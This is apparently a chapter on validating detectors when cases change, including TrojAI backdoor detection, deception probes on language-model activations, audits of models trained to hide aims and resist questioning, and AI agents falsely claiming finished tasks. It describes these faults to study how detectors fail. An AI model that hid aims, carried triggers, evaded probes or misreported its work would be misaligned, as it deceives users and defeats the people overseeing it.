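Rankings of intrusion detectors are also unstable. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, cites three careful comparisons that each rank a different type of algorithm first. Le thinks the design of the evaluations explains this better than the algorithms do, because the studies differ in ways known to change scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

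### New tasks, new models and new businesses

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, varies what is new about the cases while keeping the detection problem the same. The problem is to detect *false success*, where an AI agent tells a customer that it has finished a job, such as issuing a refund, but the database shows that it hasn't. The data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of AI model. The main detector turns the words and word pairs in a conversation into numbers and passes them to boosted decision trees.

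The detector's AUC was 0.940 on a random split and averaged 0.913 when one model family was left out of training and used for testing. It fell to 0.825 when no task appeared in both training and testing, and to 0.665 when the detector trained on airline conversations and was tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A new task or a new business therefore lowered the AUC more than a new model family did. This makes sense for a detector that works from vocabulary, because agents from different model families use much the same words when they rebook the same flight.

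Whether the drop from 0.940 to 0.825 counts as distribution shift depends on what the detector is for. If an airline's customers keep making the same few requests, the 0.940 from the random split may be a fair estimate. If they bring new requests, 0.825 is the relevant figure, and the random split was optimistic from the start.

Advani also trained a detector on 2024 models in an older version of the benchmark and tested it on newer models in the current version. Its AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.73. Advani concludes that agents still claim false success but that the wording that reveals it has changed. Because the models, tasks and benchmark all changed at once, wording may be only part of the explanation. The labels are also imperfect. They came partly from searching closing messages for set phrases, and they matched human judgement in 91.5% of the cases checked.

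### A sepsis model outside its original hospitals

In medicine, *external validation* means testing a model on patients from places that did not supply its development data. Epic's sepsis model was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before independent researchers published a large evaluation of this kind. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. The model's AUC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

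At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic had developed the model on patients treated elsewhere between 2013 and 2015, so both the hospital and the years were new. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain some of the gap.

The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A hospital that follows this advice has its own version of the model, so it can't rely on Michigan's or Epic's results and needs to run its own evaluation.

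### What retraining and monitoring can repair

Some repairs need no new labels. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained MaMaDroid on the same 2014 apps after discarding harmless ones until half the training set was malware. Its average F1 over the next two years rose from 0.32 to 0.53. It missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but raised 4,160 false alarms instead of 274. Discarding harmless apps makes the classifier more likely to flag any app as malware, but adds no information about new malware.

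That requires recent examples with known answers. Pendlebury and colleagues updated both classifiers every month, each time labeling the new apps whose classifications were least certain. The last row below gives the results when every new app is labeled.

| New apps labelled over two years | DREBIN, average F1 | MaMaDroid, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
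| 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave DREBIN more than half of the improvement that labelling all of them did. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, the 1% (709 apps) would take about nine days and all 71,988 would take about 900. Even with every app labelled, DREBIN scored well below the 0.91 it reached in cross-validation, presumably because each month's new malware arrives before anyone has labelled it.

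Labelling 50 to 100 conversations of each type from the new business also helped detect false success, raising the AUC of a simpler version of Advani's detector from about 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83.

Both results may be slightly too optimistic, because correct labels take time. The Android study took its labels from antivirus programs, whose verdicts settle only after about a year, and its apps were old enough for their verdicts to have settled. A company that retrains every month would have to use verdicts that might still change, or pay people to examine the apps.

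*Drift monitoring* means watching incoming cases and the detector's output for signs that the population has changed. Some of these signs can be seen without labels. A hospital can notice that alerts have become more frequent, and a security team can notice that apps have started using unfamiliar functions. These signs don't show whether the detector has got worse, and a detector can get worse without producing them. For example, an intrusion detector that misses a new family of attacks raises no alarms about it, so the number of alarms would look normal.

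To find out whether sensitivity has fallen, someone has to check cases that the detector did not flag. If 1% of 10,000 cases are positive, the earlier detector, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, leaves 9,415 cases unflagged, including 10 positives it missed. A reviewer would have to check about 940 unflagged cases to find one miss. If sensitivity fell to 50%, there would be 50 misses among 9,455 unflagged cases, or one in about 190. At that rate, a monthly check of 200 random unflagged cases would find about one miss on average, and none in roughly a third of months.

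The labels that are best for retraining a detector are poor for estimating its error rate. For retraining, Pendlebury and colleagues chose the apps the classifier was least certain about, and its error rate on those would greatly overstate its error rate on ordinary apps. A team that wants to retrain its detector and also know how well it works therefore needs a second set of fresh labels, on cases drawn at random.

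## When the past examples are artificial: detectors of hidden faults in AI models

Retraining and monitoring both need new cases that somebody can label correctly. Antivirus companies keep archives of real malware, and hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI models known to contain a backdoor, lie on purpose or pursue a hidden aim. Few natural cases have been found, and attackers don't usually disclose how they tampered with a model. Researchers therefore build faulty models themselves and validate their detectors on those.

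Researchers who plant a fault also know which models have it. Otherwise, a network that keeps misreading one kind of road sign may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it can be difficult to tell which. But planted faults come from a different source than the faults a detector will face later, so there may be a distribution shift from the start. Measuring it would require natural cases, which researchers lack.

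### Planting backdoors in rounds

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. They use *trojan* to mean a backdoor that leaves a model behaving normally until a particular *trigger* appears in its input. Over more than twenty rounds, evaluators at NIST, the American standards institute, and at other laboratories built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and teams of contractors wrote software to identify which models had them. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added malware detectors, game-playing agents and large language models.

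The evaluators made early trojans by pasting a traffic sign onto a street scene, adding a coloured polygon and changing the picture's label. A network trained on enough of these pictures, mixed with ordinary ones, learned to mistake one sign for another whenever the polygon was present. The evaluators often put polygons on other kinds of sign too, without changing those labels, so that the network had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. Later triggers included a colour filter over the whole image and short phrases hidden in text.

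A typical round had three sets of models. In February 2021 the evaluators published 1,007 models for training and kept back 288 for testing and 288 as a *holdout* set. Teams could submit detectors, as self-contained software packages, about once every 12 hours at most. NIST ran the detectors on the test models without showing the teams those models. The holdout set was for checking whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set by resubmitting.

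The three sets came from the same production process, and within a round the best detectors gave steady results. The early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalises a detector more when it gives the right answer a lower probability. Lower scores are better, and assigning 50% every time scores 0.693. One February 2021 submission from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored 0.322 on the test models and 0.323 on the holdout models.

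### Detectors outside their own round

The evaluators also ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. ARM-UCSD's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the other two sets. TrinitySRITrojAI's February detectors did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones. But some of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's February submissions did well on both the February and August models, and passably on the December ones.

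This last result shows success only on past cases, though Reese and colleagues count it as a success for the programme. By February the team could train on public models from the earlier rounds, whereas none of its August or December detectors did well on the February models. A buyer needs a detector that works on trojans nobody has made yet.

Cross-entropy may exaggerate these failures. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a detector that still ranked most trojaned models above clean ones could score very badly if its probabilities were poorly calibrated for the new round. Teams spent so much effort on calibration that the programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

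Even by AUC, a method could work in one round and fail in another. One method looked for a pattern in a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Although the team refitted it for each round, its AUC was 0.99 on one set of image classifiers and 0.52 on a set of models that locate objects in images. The trojans in the second set could be detected, since another detector reached 0.93.

Some of the successes may depend on how the evaluators planted the trojans. In one language-model round, the triggers were phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the models' training that they would complete it when given "mercury", which made the trojan very easy to detect. The evaluators then devised a subtler method. Fine-tuning many models from one public original also made detection easier, because a detector could compare each model's weights with the original's.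 That clue is less artificial, since a real attacker might well download a public model, tamper with it and upload it again.

The conditions a trojan had to meet to be included in a round also mattered. In the same language-model round, a trojan had to work on more than 95% of inputs containing its trigger. Four teams' detectors scored an AUC of 1.0 on the round's 12 test models. When the evaluators tried these detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst was about chance. But in a question-answering round, a similar change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users, may be satisfied with a trojan that works only occasionally.

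Detectors also wrongly flagged clean models. In most of the first twelve rounds, at least half the teams' best detectors were wrong about between 4% and 14% of the clean models, including 36 of 252 in the fifth round. "Clean" means only that nobody planted a fault, and a network can pick up a weakness by itself, for example by learning to recognise cows by the grass around them. Some of these false alarms may have found real weaknesses that an attacker could use. Reese and colleagues treat the 36 models as candidates but have not established that any of them has such a weakness. Half of the 36 were trained on the same one of eleven collections of text, so the detectors may simply have worked poorly on models trained on it.

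### What 20 out of 20 shows

Suppose a team plants faults in 20 models and its detector catches all of them. If the detector's true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of a perfect record is *s*^20. A detector that misses one fault in ten would still catch 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. The 95% lower bound is the value of *s* at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

*s* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

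The team can therefore claim a sensitivity of at least about 86%. It would need to catch 59 planted faults without a miss to claim 95%, and 299 to claim 99%.

This holds only if future faults come from the same source as the planted ones. If half of them are of a kind the team never planted, and the detector catches none of those, the lower bound on its overall sensitivity falls to 43%. Catching the planted faults in all of 299 models made by the same recipe would raise that bound to about 50%, but more such models could not raise it above 50%. The models must also be independent, and 20 made by fine-tuning one model on slight variations of one dataset may count as only a few independent cases. Testing only faulty models also doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

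### Reading a model's activations

A *deception probe* is a simple classifier that reads a language model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes how to train one. The model answers 1,000 factual questions under an instruction to be honest and again under an instruction to give false answers. At the last word or word fragment of each answer, the researcher records the activations at one layer of the network as a list of numbers *h*, which has 5,376 entries in the largest model Kumar used. Logistic regression then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

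probability of deception = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher repeats this for each layer, picks the best layer and scores the probe on answers kept out of training.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried a harder test. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived without being told to, for instance about insider trading. Kumar quotes an AUC of 0.999 for their probes on Llama 3.3 70B. If that figure held generally, probes trained on easy artificial lies would be ready to use on real ones.

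Kumar's own results are much less encouraging. The study trained probes on three kinds of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models and tested each probe on all three. These are the AUCs for the largest model:

| Probe trained on | Instructed false answers | Deceptive role-play | Answers that contradict the model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
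| Answers that contradict the model's belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was perfect on its own kind of deception and mostly useless on the others, with some AUCs far below chance. Choosing a layer to suit the new kind of deception did not help on average. However, in a smaller Gemma model, the probe trained on role-play scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the other two kinds.

A likely explanation is that probes learn something that merely accompanies lying in the training examples. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists such features from earlier studies, including negation, how probable the text is, its style and the kind of scenario. If the feature accompanies honesty in the new examples, the probe's scores reverse. TrojAI's evaluators saw something similar when they trained probes to tell when a trojan was active. When the clean examples contained no part of the trigger phrase, probes did well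 even on the model's raw input, presumably by detecting the phrase. When the evaluators ended each clean example with the trigger's last word, probes on the raw input did no better than chance, although probes on later layers still worked.

The planting method also affected these probes' performance. The best probes had an average AUC of 0.998 on trojans whose response always came right after the trigger in training, and 0.865 on those whose response came at a random later point.

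More varied training can remove some false clues. Kumar asked models to answer in styles such as a pirate's, a robot's or a poet's, and probes trained on plain answers from the largest model fell to chance on these answers. After training on four such styles, the probes averaged 0.983 on four others. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the drop and that the activations contain a usable signal. Only the style changed, though, and the kind of deception stayed the same, so more varied styles do not fix the failures in the table.

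Other studies find that probes work on some new kinds of lying but not others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which flatter the user, and on a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. Training a separate probe for each type of deception only partly solves this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the probe trained for a given type ranked among the top three for that type in 8 of 16 cases.

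*Telling FIBS* (2026), which used newer models, has the best recent results. It trained probes on one class of falsehood, which it calls contextual, and tested them on another, called introspective, which includes politically motivated falsehoods. On the political ones, all four types of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. The models seem to have got the tendency to produce these political falsehoods from their developers rather than the researchers, which would make them closer to natural cases than most. The study differs from Kumar's in its models, training data and probes, so it is hard to say which of these explains the difference in results. Both sets of results are compatible with the idea that probes work on new lies that are similar enough to the training lies, but nobody can yet say in advance how similar they need to be.

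### Whether the examples are lies at all

Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers in Kumar's first dataset may not have been lies, because the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probes scored these correct answers just as high as the false ones. They therefore detected when the model had been told to lie, whether or not it did. Kumar notes that the probes could have been responding to an intention to deceive or just to the instruction itself.

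Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this kind of doubt affects the whole field. They want a detector for *strategic deception*, meaning systematic attempts to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example as strategic deception requires a claim about what the model believes and wants, and they see three obstacles to making that claim confidently.

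One problem is that a deceptive act may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any thought of what its owner will believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The same doubt applies to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained language models to misbehave when a trigger phrase appeared. TrojAI can ignore this doubt because a trojan is dangerous whatever causes the misbehavior, but it matters a great deal for a deception detector, since reflexes and deliberate deception may have little in common inside the model.

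Role-play is another obstacle. Assistants are normally reluctant to deceive, so researchers often place them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception, and the model may take this as a request to play a character. The remaining obstacle is that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so that a statement contradicting its usual answer is sincere at the time.

The most practical response is to detect only *lying*. This avoids the question of why the model says something, but somebody still has to establish whether the model believes it. The UK AI Security Institute has released lies and honest answers labelled by the model's belief, which *The Geometry of Lies* used as a held-out test. A good score on such a test shows only that a probe detects lies, and even a probe that catches every lie would miss a model that deceives by choosing which truths to tell.

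A second reply is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which may state outright an intention to mislead. Smith and colleagues accept this as sound for current models but doubt that it will remain a complete solution. Researchers can also test by experiment whether a behaviour is a reflex. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about the owner's beliefs. With a language model, researchers can change what the prompt implies about the listener and see whether the deception changes too. Smith and colleagues recommend this, but each behaviour needs careful study, so large test sets take a lot of work to build.

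Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, as similar generalisation has happened elsewhere in machine learning. *Telling FIBS* gives this some support. The failures on sycophantic lies are also weaker evidence against it than they first seem, because Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from their target on the ground that ordinary behavioural tests can measure it. But confirming that a detector works on strategic deception would require confirmed examples of strategic deception. Until there are some, a high AUC is mainly evidence that the detector works on the kinds of lie in the test set.

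### Models with planted aims

Researchers who audit models for hidden aims have tried to make their planted examples harder and more varied. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model that secretly exploited flaws in the scoring used to train it, and three found this aim. *AuditBench* (2026) points out that such an exercise needs human auditors and cannot be repeated once they know the answer. It therefore provides models with different hidden behaviours so that researchers can compare auditing tools.

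*AuditBench* also argues that a model which confesses when asked is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aim. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes two stages of training used to prevent such confessions. The first stage trained each model on synthetic documents or transcripts until it had the unusual behaviour. The second trained it on conversations in which it had withstood questioning, and in one version also penalised it for defending itself badly. Such training can defeat standard detection techniques. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that they had an accuracy of 0% on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained never to admit its hidden aim.

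Planting a fault can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models against preset criteria before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If an auditing tool had found nothing in the other six, the reason might have been the failed planting rather than the tool.

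The study's own method, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters to expose hidden behaviour, worked on all seven. By the calculation used for 20 out of 20, that gives a 95% lower bound of about 65% on the success rate, and the bound applies only to models whose hidden behaviour is plain enough to pass the check. The probes in *Telling FIBS* also did well on most of that paper's models with planted aims, but their AUC was only 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics.

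A planted model can pass such a check and still be a poor stand-in for a natural one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a planted model should show its behaviour reliably, keep the general abilities of the model it came from, and remain natural in other respects, including its activations. Its review of earlier work reports how often the planted behaviour appeared in *Sleeper Agents* and in the 2025 auditing exercise, but reports no check in either on whether the activations looked natural. Probes use only activations. If planting an aim leaves a trace in them, a probe could score perfectly on planted models by detecting that trace, but miss a model that had acquired the same aim in ordinary training.

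## Repeated scoring on a hidden test set

TrojAI's evaluators kept a holdout set to catch teams that had fitted their detectors to the hidden test models through repeated submissions. A team can do this without seeing any test cases, because each score gives the team some information about the answers.

Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant's answers score 60. The entrant changes its first answer from yes to no, submits again and scores 61, so the right answer must be no. A hundred such changes would recover the whole answer key. Most entrants instead keep an idea if the score rises and drop it if the score falls, which fits their system to chance features of the test cases more slowly. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a slow information leak". *Adaptive overfitting* is a gain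 in score that comes from such feedback and does not carry over to new cases from the same source. It is part of the optimism, *P* − *A*, for an entrant's system.

### Systems fixed in advance

Suppose an organiser scores *k* systems on *n* cases drawn at random from a population, and the entrants finished their systems before anyone saw a score. A system's true score is the share of the population it would get right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard argument for how far the reported scores can differ from the true scores.

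For a single system, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an error larger than ε at no more than 2exp(−2*n*ε²). The chance that at least one of *k* systems has an error that large is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2*k*exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk the organiser is willing to run, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With δ = 0.05, the largest error in percentage points is:

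| Systems scored | 100 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 | 3.0 |

These are upper limits, and typical errors are smaller. The highest-scoring of the 1,000 guessing rules discussed earlier would score about 16 points too high on 100 cases, while the limit for 1,000 systems is 23 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of systems. Scoring a million systems instead of one roughly doubles it, and using a hundred times as many cases cuts it to a tenth.

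### When submissions depend on earlier scores

The bound assumes that the test cases did not influence the systems. This is true of an entrant's first submission, but not after the entrant changes the system in response to a score, because the score depends on those cases.

To fix the argument, the bound would have to cover every system the entrant might have submitted. A score on 100 cases can take 101 values, so even if the entrant follows a fixed plan, the second submission could be any of 101 systems, the third any of 101², and the *k*th any of 101^(*k*−1). The logarithm of 101^(*k*−1) grows in proportion to *k*, so the margin now grows with the square root of *k* instead of the square root of log *k*.

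Blum and Hardt show that errors really can grow this fast, using an attack on a test with two possible answers per case:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on these cases, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. On 100 cases, the final list would score about 61% on average after 25 random submissions, 71% after 100 and 86% after 400. On new cases it would still score 50%. The gap after 400 submissions is therefore about 36 points, while the bound for 400 systems fixed in advance is 22 points.

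In a simulation, Blum and Hardt ran the attack against a leaderboard that scored answers on 4,000 of 12,000 cases. The leaderboard score was well above chance, but the same answers did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and then does the following for each submission:

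1. Score it on the hidden set without telling the entrant.
2. If the score beats the last released score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it.
3. Otherwise, release the last score again.

Here is a short run with a step of 5 points:

| Submission | Score on the hidden set | Score needed for a new release | Released score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | any | 60 |
| 2 | 63.9 | above 65 | 60 |
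| 3 | 66.8 | above 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 64.0 | above 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 70.1 | above 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 72.3 | above 75 | 70 |

The second submission was better than the first and the fourth was worse than the third, but the entrant sees no change either time. They learn only that neither submission was a large improvement, so they can't accumulate small gains that are due to luck.

If the released score moves in steps of 5 points, it can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100. A list of when the score rose and to what value therefore contains everything the entrant could have seen. There are far fewer such lists than sequences of exact scores, and the logarithm of their number grows with ln *k* instead of *k*. Blum and Hardt prove that the best released score stays within an error of the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however entrants choose their submissions. No method can have an error below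 the order of √(ln *k* / *n*).

The guarantee is little use for small tests. Ignoring the constant, the bound for 10,000 submissions is 52 percentage points on 100 cases and about 6 points on 100,000 cases. The step size is also hard to choose, because a large step hides real progress. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the step from the data. It releases a score only if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference in error between the new submission and the best earlier one.

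They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Its ranking differed from Kaggle's by only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Kaggle's leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that contest, so this is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

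*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that badly biases the original Ladder, and a variant with random noise that resists the attack. The noise lowers the guaranteed error on *n* test cases from the order of *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a drop from about 4.6 percentage points to 2.5 on 10,000 cases.

The simplest version of the Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, so it fails if a team opens several accounts, as some do. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a dental imaging contest, who found different accounts submitting results with identical scores across many test cases. The organisers had allowed each team one ranked submission, and removed the duplicates after the accounts' owners did not reply. Blum and Hardt's alternative keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard, so it doesn't matter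 who submits.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder tracks only the best result so far, but researchers often want an answer to every query they run on a holdout set, including how well their failed attempts scored. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues published a method for this in *Science* in 2015.

In the simplest form of the algorithm, the researcher asks a question such as "how accurate is this model?", and the algorithm computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout set. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout answer plus random noise. For example, with a threshold of 3 points, if a model has 80% accuracy in training and 79% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 80%. If a model has 90% in training and 79% on the holdout, it might return 79.6%. The researcher therefore learns about the holdout set mainly when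 a model has overfitted the training data, which is when the information is most useful.

The theory behind this comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for protecting people whose records are in a database. An algorithm meets the standard if changing any one record barely changes the probability of each possible output. A researcher who sees only such outputs can learn about the population but very little about the quirks of particular cases. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that this protection weakens only gradually as queries accumulate, even if each query depends on earlier answers.

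The number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout set's size. With exact scores, the random-answer attack can do serious damage after about as many submissions as there are cases. For 10,000 cases, that is roughly ten thousand uses with exact scores, compared with a hundred million under the square, although the constants could change both figures a lot. Under a standard assumption about what computers can calculate quickly, no practical algorithm can do much better than the square.

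Another way to prevent the problem is to make researchers declare every analysis in advance, as with the sealed lists described earlier. Hardt thinks this is too restrictive for most modern data analysis, and expects that attempts to limit what data scientists do will fail.

### What happened in 120 competitions

In a typical Kaggle competition, entrants receive all the test cases without answers. Kaggle randomly splits the cases into two parts and doesn't disclose which cases are in which part. During the competition, entrants see only their scores on the *public* part. Scores on the *private* part decide the winners at the end. "Public" refers to the scores, since the answers to both parts are hidden.

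This arrangement makes adaptive overfitting measurable, because entrants got feedback from one part but not the other, and a random split means the two parts differ only by chance. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. For competitions scored by accuracy, they looked at all submissions, then at the top 10% by public score, which should be the most overfitted. They also checked whether the gaps between the two scores were larger than chance alone would produce.

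The study found little or no overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. One of the four competitions it examined most closely had 35,247 submissions and only 696 public test cases. In the worst case, that many submissions could have made the public score meaningless, yet the study treats this competition as representative.

Most of the exceptions had another explanation. In a contest on decoding brain recordings, the organisers divided the test data by person, so the public and private parts came from different people. Others had tiny test sets, such as one with 400 public and 100 private cases.

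In *Kaggle Chronicles*, an analysis of 15 years of competitions that is not peer reviewed, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) find that public and private scores differ by 5% to 10% on average. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, though it appears to show much more overfitting. They measure each difference as a share of the range of public scores, ignore its direction, and include competitions whose private cases came from a later period, so chance and changed cases add to their figure.

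Several things could explain why the Kaggle results differ from the theory. Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants may use the leaderboard much as the Ladder would. If entrants only check whether a new submission scores well above their previous best, they learn little about the test cases.

Entrants also submit similar systems. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt found that the best submissions tended to fail on the same cases. If two equally good systems get different results on a share *d* of the *n* cases, luck can affect the difference between their scores only on that share, and the difference has a standard deviation of about √(*d*/*n*). On 1,000 cases, this is 0.7 points if the systems differ on 5% of cases, compared with 2.2 points for two independent guessers. Luck therefore tends to raise the top score much less among a thousand near-copies of a system than among a thousand unrelated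 systems.

Tests with many possible answers per question may also be harder to overfit. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are only two options, but leaves nine possibilities if there are ten.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether limiting test set reuse makes results more reliable. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that overfitting was small, because Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit. Entrants also knew that a different set of cases would decide the prizes, which gave them a reason not to chase small gains in the public score. The study covers only classification competitions run under those rules.

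It is also unclear how far the result applies to automated search, in which software proposes thousands of changes to a system and keeps those that score best. Many attempts are not necessarily a problem. If the software drew up a million candidates before seeing any scores, the bound on 10,000 cases would be 3 points. The risk comes from building each candidate on the last and keeping every small gain, as the random-answer attack does. People's habits may have protected Kaggle's leaderboards, but a program that follows the exact score would lack that protection unless someone built it in. The 2019 study cannot settle this because its entrants were mostly people working by hand. A study of automated search could use the same design, splitting the test cases at random and giving feedback from only one part.

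Some automated searches do not leak the hidden test set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that solve a puzzle by repeatedly revising a candidate solution. The programs check each revision against the worked examples that come with the puzzle, so they can make thousands of revisions without learning anything from the hidden answers.

### What a public–private gap can show

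The *public–private gap* is a system's score on the public part of a test minus its score on the private part. When Kaggle splits a test at random, the gap is a fair estimate of adaptive overfitting plus chance. If the two parts differ in other ways, the gap can also reflect those differences.

Facebook and several partners ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle in 2020 to encourage better detectors of faked video. Entrants trained mainly on clips of paid actors, but the hidden set that decided the prizes also included videos from the internet. By the usual account, the best accuracy was about 83% on the public test set and about 65% on the hidden one. Adaptive overfitting may have contributed to the 18-point fall, but the unfamiliar videos could have caused all of it, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

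The hidden cases can also come from a later time. In a contest run by the trading firm Optiver, entrants predicted closing prices of Nasdaq stocks. Their public scores came close to perfect, but their private scores, which depended on prices after the deadline, improved only slightly. In another contest, M5 Forecasting, entrants predicted sales at Walmart. Many multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores because sales were rising, but this fitted the forecasts to the public period. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years but did not in June 2016, and some teams that had avoided the multiplier climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. If the public and private sets had been split at random, both would have included days from the same weeks, and the multiplier would have looked like a real improvement.

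A gap can also be mostly luck. Bönisch and Losaria report an unusually large one in a contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, which had only about 310 samples and scores close to random. Large changes in rank are even weaker evidence. Roelofs and colleagues point out that small random differences can reorder entrants when many of them have nearly equal scores.

A gap of zero between public and private scores also doesn't show that a system will work on future cases. On a random split, the hip fracture network described earlier would have had almost no gap, however much it relied on differences between scanners.

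### ARC Prize's hidden sets

The ARC Prize Foundation has run public contests on hidden tests for several years and has twice redesigned its tests in response to problems with them. Its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles published by François Chollet in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, list four groups of puzzles:

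- 400 public puzzles for training
- 400 public puzzles for evaluation, which researchers can use to score their own systems
- 100 *semi-private* puzzles, which the foundation doesn't publish but does send to commercial models when it tests them, so the companies could log them
- 100 private puzzles, which entrants' software must solve on a machine with no internet access

The private puzzles didn't change between 2019 and 2024, and four competitions used them for their running leaderboards. Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores on them, and warn of a significant risk of overfitting. The number could be higher, since teams made 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some may not have received a score. The bound for 100 cases would be 25 points if teams had fixed 10,000 systems in advance, but they didn't, so even that bound doesn't apply.

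There is little direct evidence, however, that overfitting happened. Submitting random answers would not have produced it, because a guessed grid is almost never right. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, scored 53.5% on the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that their system scored 56.0% on the semi-private puzzles, which the competition's leaderboard had not used. The 2020 winner scored about 20% on the private puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones. But with 100 puzzles in each set, the difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the ARChitects' private score could still have been inflated by ten points.

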